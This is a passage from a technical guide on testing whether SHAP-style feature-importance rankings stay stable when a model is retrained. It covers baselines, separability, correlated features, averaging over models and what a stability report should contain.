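What the analyst recomputes also matters. The procedure in *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) picks the features with the highest average absolute SHAP scores, then fits a linear model to the black-box model's outputs using only those features. It bootstraps the explanation rows 50 times and measures how much the linear coefficients change, on a scale where 1 means no change. Average scores over 20 repetitions ranged from 0.988 for power plant data to 0.641 for California house prices.

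These figures describe the stability of the coefficients, not the ranking, because the procedure keeps the selected features fixed in every bootstrap sample. In the house-price example, average occupancy has the second-highest SHAP score, 0.194, compared with 0.141 for the third. But its coefficient is close to zero and could be positive or negative, so the coefficient's stability is only 0.149. A feature can therefore matter to a model without having a consistent direction. To test the ranking, the analyst would have to rank the features again in each bootstrap sample. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals don't account for the ranking and selection step.

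### Why the top can hold when the full order does not

The highest-ranked features often have the largest gaps between their scores. Suppose a model has 20 features, the first scores 0.30, and each later score is 80 percent of the one before. If every difference between neighbours has a standard deviation of 0.2, separating first from second place takes 43 rows, separating eighth from ninth takes 971, and separating the last two takes about 130,000. A sample of 1,000 rows would get the top eight mostly right, but much of the order below them would depend on chance.

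The number of rows needed to rank two neighbouring features reliably depends on the noise in their scores as well as the gap between them. If the standard deviations shrank in proportion to the scores, every pair of neighbours would need the same number of rows.

Tau over all the features can be low even when the top features are ranked perfectly. Twenty features form 190 pairs, of which 66 involve only the bottom 12. If the top eight keep their ranks and the other 12 land in random order, tau averages 0.65. If those 12 are completely reversed, tau falls to 0.31.

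This floor is a useful check on published figures. Suppose a bootstrap gives an average tau of 0.98 over the original top eight features but only 0.22 over all 20. Disorder among the bottom 12 alone can't explain the 0.22. Some of them must have moved above features in the top eight, which tau over those eight doesn't measure. Also reporting the top-8 overlap would show these moves.

Sometimes the features at the bottom of a ranking are tied, so they have no true order. Neuhof and Benjamini explained a model with 118 features, trained on data from a search engine for places, and 31 of the features had a score of exactly zero. The rank interval for each of these covered all 31 of the lowest ranks, and if the model never uses these features, adding rows would not narrow the intervals. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest filtering out such features before ranking the rest.

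However, the top of a ranking isn't always its most stable part. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model of buildings' heating needs has average absolute SHAP scores of 0.266, 0.255, 0.253, 0.205 and 0.140 for its five leading features. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.2, it would take about 38,000 rows to resolve the 0.002 gap between second and third place, but only 37 rows to resolve the 0.065 gap between fourth and fifth.

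An analyst who considers such near-ties unimportant can choose a tolerance rather than try to resolve every gap. Goldwasser and Hooker describe a method by Kariyappa and colleagues that accepts a wrong feature in the top $k$ if its score is within a chosen distance of the true top $k$. They see this as a weakness because the resulting set may be wrong, but the tolerance makes the sample size predictable. With a tolerance of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, 385 rows keep the risk of a serious error for any one pair at about 2.5 percent, even if the true gap is 0.002.

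## Running a stability test and finding the cause of a low tau

Once the sample is large enough, the analyst can compare the feature rankings of the original and retrained models. A low tau between these rankings can have causes unrelated to the model, so the test needs a baseline, which is the tau between repeated explanations of one unchanged model.

### The procedure

1. Fix everything except the model: the explanation rows, the background rows that supply replacement values, the output scale, the list of random seeds, and the choice between signed and absolute scores.
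2. Explain the original model about 20 times, changing only the explainer's seed. The average tau between pairs of runs is the baseline.
3. Run both models on every input the method queries, including those with features removed, and record how much the output changes for each feature set.
4. Explain the changed model with the same 20 seeds, and compute its own baseline as well.
5. Compute the average tau between the two models and compare it with both baselines.
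6. List every pair that changed order, with its gap before and after.

Running the original model twice with the same seed should give exactly the same scores. If it doesn't, the analyst has missed a source of randomness.

In step 5, tau should come from pairs of runs with different seeds so that it can be compared fairly with the baselines. Two runs with the same seed share much of their sampling noise, so their rankings agree more than those of two independent runs would. The score change should come from runs with the same seed, because they measure it more precisely.

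The explanation rows should include some predictions the model is unsure about. Mikriukov and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much predictions varied across an ensemble of models, and found a strong negative correlation between uncertainty and explanation stability. They changed the inputs rather than the model, so the result may not fully apply to retraining. Still, testing only confident predictions could make the rankings look more stable than they are.

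### The test on the running example

With five features, the analyst can evaluate all 32 feature sets. If the background rows are also fixed, every run gives the same scores, so both baseline taus are 1. The tau between the two models is 0.8, and the explainer's randomness can't be why it is below 1.

Step 3 shows where the models differ.

| Feature sets | Number of sets | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
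| With C but not B | 8 | +0.012 |
| With B but not C | 8 | −0.012 |
| With both or neither | 16 | 0 |

The pattern in the first two rows points to the cause: the retrained model relies slightly more on C and slightly less on B.

Only B and C swapped, with a gap of 0.02 before and 0.004 after. The original gap is below the threshold for signed Shapley values, which is twice the output change, or 0.024, so the output change could have caused the swap. If C and D had swapped, the output change could not have been the cause, because their gap of 0.05 is above the threshold. The analyst would then look for different background rows, sampling noise or queries missing from step 3.

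Most models have too many features for an exact calculation. Suppose the explainer had instead sampled 100 feature sets per feature, giving each score an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Two runs with different seeds | Chance that B and C change order | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the original model | 14% | 0.97 |
| Both on the retrained model | 48% | 0.90 |
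| One on each model | 59% | 0.88 |

Two runs on the retrained model agree only slightly better than 0.88, because that model's gap of 0.004 is too small for this explainer to resolve. The original model's baseline is clearly higher, so an analyst who computed only that baseline would overstate the effect of retraining. A single comparison would be even less informative, since it would nearly always give either 0.8 or 1.

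Same-seed runs can still measure the change with only a few shared feature sets, because retraining adds exactly 0.012 to C's contribution in every set. If each run drew its own sample of 100 sets, the estimated change would have a standard error of 0.014, which is larger than the change itself.

### Near-equal scores and explainer randomness

If the score gaps within the swapped pairs are small both before and after the change, near-equal scores are the likely cause. If the baselines are low, the explainer is too noisy. These two causes often occur together.

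The separability measure that Conti and colleagues use combines the gap and the noise. If the scores of two features over repeated runs have the probability curves $p$ and $q$, their separability is

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}.$$

It is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. For two normal curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres a distance $g$ apart, it equals

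$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{g}{2\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the separability of B and C is 0.81 for the original model and 0.27 for the retrained one.

Sampling four times as many feature sets halves $\sigma$ and raises these values to 0.98 and 0.47, which settles the order of B and C in the original model. The gap in the retrained model is a fifth as large, so reaching the same separability there takes 25 times as many feature sets. It is usually better to report B and C as tied than to keep sampling.

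Conti and colleagues also define a ranking's k-stability, the largest $k$ for which every pair among the top $k$ features has a separability above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, $k$ is 2 for both models in the running example, because A is well separated from B and from C. But the top two features are A and B in one model and A and C in the other. The definition compares only features inside the top $k$, so it doesn't account for a nearly tied feature just below the cut-off. An analyst who needs a reliable top two should also compare the second-ranked feature with every lower one, as Goldwasser and Hooker's test does.

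Sampling more feature sets or averaging the scores over several runs raises a low baseline. If the background rows vary between runs, using more of them also raises it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* includes a control experiment that uses a baseline to separate explainer noise from the effect of retraining. On breast-cancer data with 30 features, and therefore 435 feature pairs, it compares 20 explanations of one neural network, each using a new draw of background rows, with explanations of 20 retrained networks. A pair counts as unstable if its flip rate, the frequency with which its order changes, exceeds 10 percent.

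| What varied | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| Background draw, 50 rows | 47 (11%) |
| Background draw, 200 rows | 18 (4%) |
| The trained network | 380 (87%) |

Here the explainer accounts for only a small part of the disagreement, and a larger background sample would not have made the retrained networks agree. On other datasets the explainer can account for most of the disagreement, as it did on the larger datasets in Hwang and colleagues' repeated SHAP runs.

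### Correlated features

Correlation is a likely cause of a low tau when the features that swap ranks are strongly correlated, keep swapping when the model is retrained on the same data, and have a combined score that stays about the same. The analyst can check for repeated swaps by retraining the original model several times, changing only the random seed.

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that, for such pairs, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce, and complete if it orders every pair without ties. The theorem assumes the paper's "Rashomon property", which means that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher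 and another that scores the second higher.

Features B and C illustrate the proof. The original model scores B higher, and the retrained model scores C higher. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models. Either order is unfaithful to one of the models.

Correlation matters only as a reason to expect models that disagree; the proof doesn't use it. The paper argues that disagreement is inevitable when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged and a partly random training procedure treats them alike. Each feature then has a probability of one half of ranking above the other. The argument also requires that the two scores almost never tie exactly, which the paper acknowledges it proves only informally.

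Real features are rarely interchangeable. In a set of 32,581 Lending Club loans, the applicant's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributes about three times as much to the model. The paper found no unstable pairs in this dataset. Instability also requires randomness in training. In the paper's test of XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, 50 seeds gave identical rankings when random sampling of rows and columns was turned off.

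The theorem's stability requirement is also much stricter than a high tau. If a model has 100 features and its retrained versions disagree about only one interchangeable pair, the average tau is 0.9998, but no single complete ranking is faithful to all the versions. The theorem rules out perfect agreement, but the analyst still has to measure the size of the disagreement.

### How many pairs swapped in 50 models

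The main experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* used 50 XGBoost models on the breast-cancer data. When the models differed only in their seeds, 102 of the 435 feature pairs (23 percent) were unstable. When each model had its own random train-test split, 162 pairs (37 percent) were unstable.

The paper attributes the difference to the changing test rows, but a new split also changes the training rows, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. It still shows why the analyst should keep the explanation rows the same when comparing models.

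The 10 percent threshold is easy to reach. The highest flip rate with fixed test rows was 0.51, which is possible only if the flip rate is the share of model pairs that disagree. By that definition, a pair counts as unstable when as few as three of the 50 models disagree with the rest.

A survey in the same paper covered 77 public datasets, with 20 XGBoost models for each. At least one correlated pair was unstable in 52 of the datasets (68 percent). One unstable pair was enough for a dataset to count, so datasets with many features were more likely to be counted. The share was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for the rest. The survey shows that unstable pairs are common, but not that most rankings are mostly unstable.

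The paper also proposes a test that needs only five retrained models. For each pair of features, it divides the average difference between their scores by its standard error:

$$Z = \frac{|\text{average difference}|}{s/\sqrt M},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference across $M$ models. The paper says that a pair with $Z$ of at least 1.96 has a flip rate of about 2.5 percent or less. This contradicts its own formula for the share of models with the less common order, which is approximately $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt M)$. At $Z = 1.96$, that share is 19 percent with five models and 35 percent with 25. Training more models gives a better estimate of the average gap, but it doesn't make the individual models agree.

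This may also explain why the test missed so many unstable pairs. On the breast-cancer data, it flagged 47 pairs, all correctly, but well over 100 were unstable. A more direct method is to count how many of the retrained models rank each feature first.

### Grouping correlated features or averaging over models

One remedy is to score correlated features as a group. If B and C are strongly correlated, the analyst can add their Shapley values. The total is 0.34 before and after retraining, so the grouped ranking stays the same and tau rises to 1.

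Grouping also changes what the ranking means. A ranked first with a score of 0.30, but the group now ranks above it. An analyst who chose the groups after seeing the result could deliberately move features up or down, so the groups should be chosen beforehand from the correlations.

Top-k comparisons can also use groups. *MCIR*, by Sengupta and colleagues, puts features with a correlation of at least 0.85 in one group, then divides the number of groups two top-k lists share by the number of groups that appear in either list. For the lists A, B and A, C, the ordinary Jaccard index is 1/3, but the grouped version is 1 if B and C are in the same group. *MCIR* reports both versions, which shows whether the lists differ in substance or only in which of two similar features they include.

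*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends averaging over models instead. The analyst trains $M$ models with different seeds and ranks features by their average score. Suppose the difference between two features' scores has an average of $g$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across models. To keep the chance of a wrong order at or below 5 percent, the analyst needs about

$$M = \left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{g}\right)^2$$

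models. This is the earlier normal formula for sample size, with models in place of rows and a one-sided limit.

The formula gives about 120 models for worst perimeter and worst area, the least stable pair of features in the breast-cancer data. The paper measured how often averages over different numbers of models ranked these two features differently.

| Models averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
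| Flip rate | 45% | 44% | 45% | 30% | 0% |

The last figure, zero, is probably an artefact, because only 50 models were available and an average of all 50 is the same every time. The paper instead presents it as a sign that averaging had resolved the order. Averaging 25 models, which the paper recommends as a general minimum, left the order of this pair far from settled.

Averaging importance scores across models discards the order within a group of interchangeable features. Their average scores converge as the number of models grows, so the correct result is a tie. With a finite number of models, one feature will still come out slightly ahead, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring ties.

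Second, the average no longer describes the model in use. One of the paper's simulations used 25 models trained on loan applications with five correlated income features. For 43.2 percent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the model. Averaging gives each applicant a single reason, but the deployed model may have rejected the applicant for a different one. When the order in a particular model matters, the paper advises reporting that model's own scores, with a warning, alongside the average.

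### The near-duplicate test

An analyst can test how a method divides credit between similar features by adding a near-copy of one feature and retraining the model. Suppose the analyst copies A, and the retrained model is additive and uses both versions equally. A's Shapley value of 0.30 is then split into 0.15 for each version, so A falls from first place to below B and C, even though the copy added no information.

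Sengupta and colleagues designed the MCIR score for this situation. Their test uses three features with standard normal values and the output

$$Q = X_1 + 0.5X_3 + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance 0.25. Feature 2 is a noisy copy of feature 1, with correlation $\alpha$, and the output doesn't use it. Once we know feature 1, feature 2 adds no information about the output, so its MCIR score is 0 for every $\alpha$. Its ordinary correlation with the output, in contrast, grows with $\alpha$.

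That result depends on comparing feature 2 with feature 1 and not the reverse. If the score for feature 1 also has to exclude whatever feature 2 provides, it works out as

$$\frac{\ln(3-2\alpha^2)}{\ln 3}.$$

This is 1 when the copy is unrelated, 0.29 at a correlation of 0.9, and 0 for an exact copy. Feature 3 has half the coefficient but scores 0.39 when compared with feature 1, so it ranks above feature 1 well before the copy is exact. With exact copies, both versions of the most important feature score 0.

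Sengupta and colleagues say that the data alone can't identify which of two exact copies is the original. They suggest scoring the copies as a group or using outside knowledge. A user who treated MCIR as a measure of what the model relies on could discard both copies. The paper reports MCIR's clearest gains over other methods in tests with added near-duplicates, and mixed results on real data.

### A changed background distribution

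If tau falls when an analyst changes the background data but keeps the model fixed, the background is the cause. The background can easily change by accident when the analyst retrains on new data and the software draws its background rows from the training data.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compared two ways of drawing replacement values for the same random forests. Each feature's score was the average change in the output when its value was replaced, which is a removal-based score but not a Shapley value. The first method drew replacements from the whole training set. The second drew them from the 20, 50 or 200 training rows nearest to the explained case, with distance measured on the two features most correlated with the one being replaced.

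| Dataset (8 features) | Tau, 20 nearest rows | 50 nearest | 200 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Medical insurance | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Each figure is an average over 20 predictions. With 28 pairs of features, a tau of 0.47 means about seven pairs changed order, and 0.81 means about three did. The model was the same throughout, so its output on any given input did not change.

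Some of the disagreement will be sampling noise. In a separate check with 100 background rows, Oh found that a score's standard deviation between repeated draws was about 8 percent of the score. A baseline tau between two draws of the same kind would show how much this noise affects the rankings. But noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two datasets, and Oh found the largest changes in strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude.

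Neither ranking is wrong, because the two methods estimate different quantities. The first uses marginal removal and the second approximates conditional removal, so more samples won't make the rankings agree. The analyst should choose one background, use it for both models and report it. If the new model needs a new background, the analyst can explain both models with both backgrounds and see which change, model or background, alters the ranking.

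### A real change in what the model uses

The remaining possible cause of a low tau is a real difference between the models. The signs of this are high baselines, an identical background, and output changes that follow a pattern across feature sets, as they do for B and C. The gap after the swap should also be large compared with the explainer's noise.

To learn whether an update caused the change, the analyst can train several models on the old data and several on the new. If C ranks above B in 2 of 20 old models and 18 of 20 new ones, the update changed the ranking. If C ranks above B in about half of each group, the swap came from randomness in training, and B and C belong in a tied group.

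The report should include any real change in which features a model uses, even if its predictions and accuracy stay the same. Lin and colleagues' two classifiers make the same predictions on realistic data but use different features. If one of those features were a proxy for ethnicity, a switch between the models could matter a great deal to a regulator. Averaging the two models' importance scores would raise the apparent stability and hide the switch.

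In the running example, the exact scores show a real but tiny change. A lender who gives two reasons has to report that the second one changed from B to C because each score changed by 0.012.

### Why a high tau does not show that the ranking is correct

A method that always returned the features in alphabetical order would have a tau of 1 for every pair of models, so it would pass any stability test while revealing nothing about either model. The same is true of a random ranking with a fixed seed.

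Separability has the same limitation. Conti and colleagues prove that it approaches 1 if a method's scores converge to the features' true importances, but it would also approach 1 if the scores converged to distinct but wrong values. SHAP's separability was 1 throughout on the two datasets where its scores hardly varied between runs, but that is no evidence that the scores are right.

Correctness has to be tested separately from stability. One test is to explain a model whose important features are known, such as a formula that uses only two of five features, and check that the other three score zero. Another is to change the model in a known way and check that the ranking changes accordingly. The alphabetical ranking fails both tests because it doesn't depend on the model.

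A third option is the deletion test, which replaces the highest-ranked features with background values and measures how much the output changes. On wine-quality data, Oh found an average change of 0.155 for SHAP's ranking, 0.148 for LIME's and 0.097 for a random one. Both methods clearly beat the random ranking, but the average tau between SHAP and LIME on these predictions was only 0.50, so two quite different rankings did almost equally well. The test can identify a useless ranking, but it can't determine which of two reasonable ones is correct.

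Stability can even come at the expense of correctness. Averaging over 50 models makes the ranking more repeatable and less faithful to each model.

### What to report

A report on a stability test should contain:

- the two models, the output scale, the attribution method, and whether the ranking uses signed or absolute scores;
- the explanation rows, the background rows, the number of sampled feature sets and the seeds;
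- the largest output change over the inputs the method queried, including those with features removed;
- the tau between the models, the version of tau, the number of features, and both baselines with the number of runs;
- every swapped pair, with its gap before and after, its correlation, and how often each order occurred in retrained models;
- any tied groups and the rule that defined them, along with the deployed model's own ranking if the main result is an average;
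- the likely cause of the swaps, and the separate evidence that the ranking reflects what the model does.
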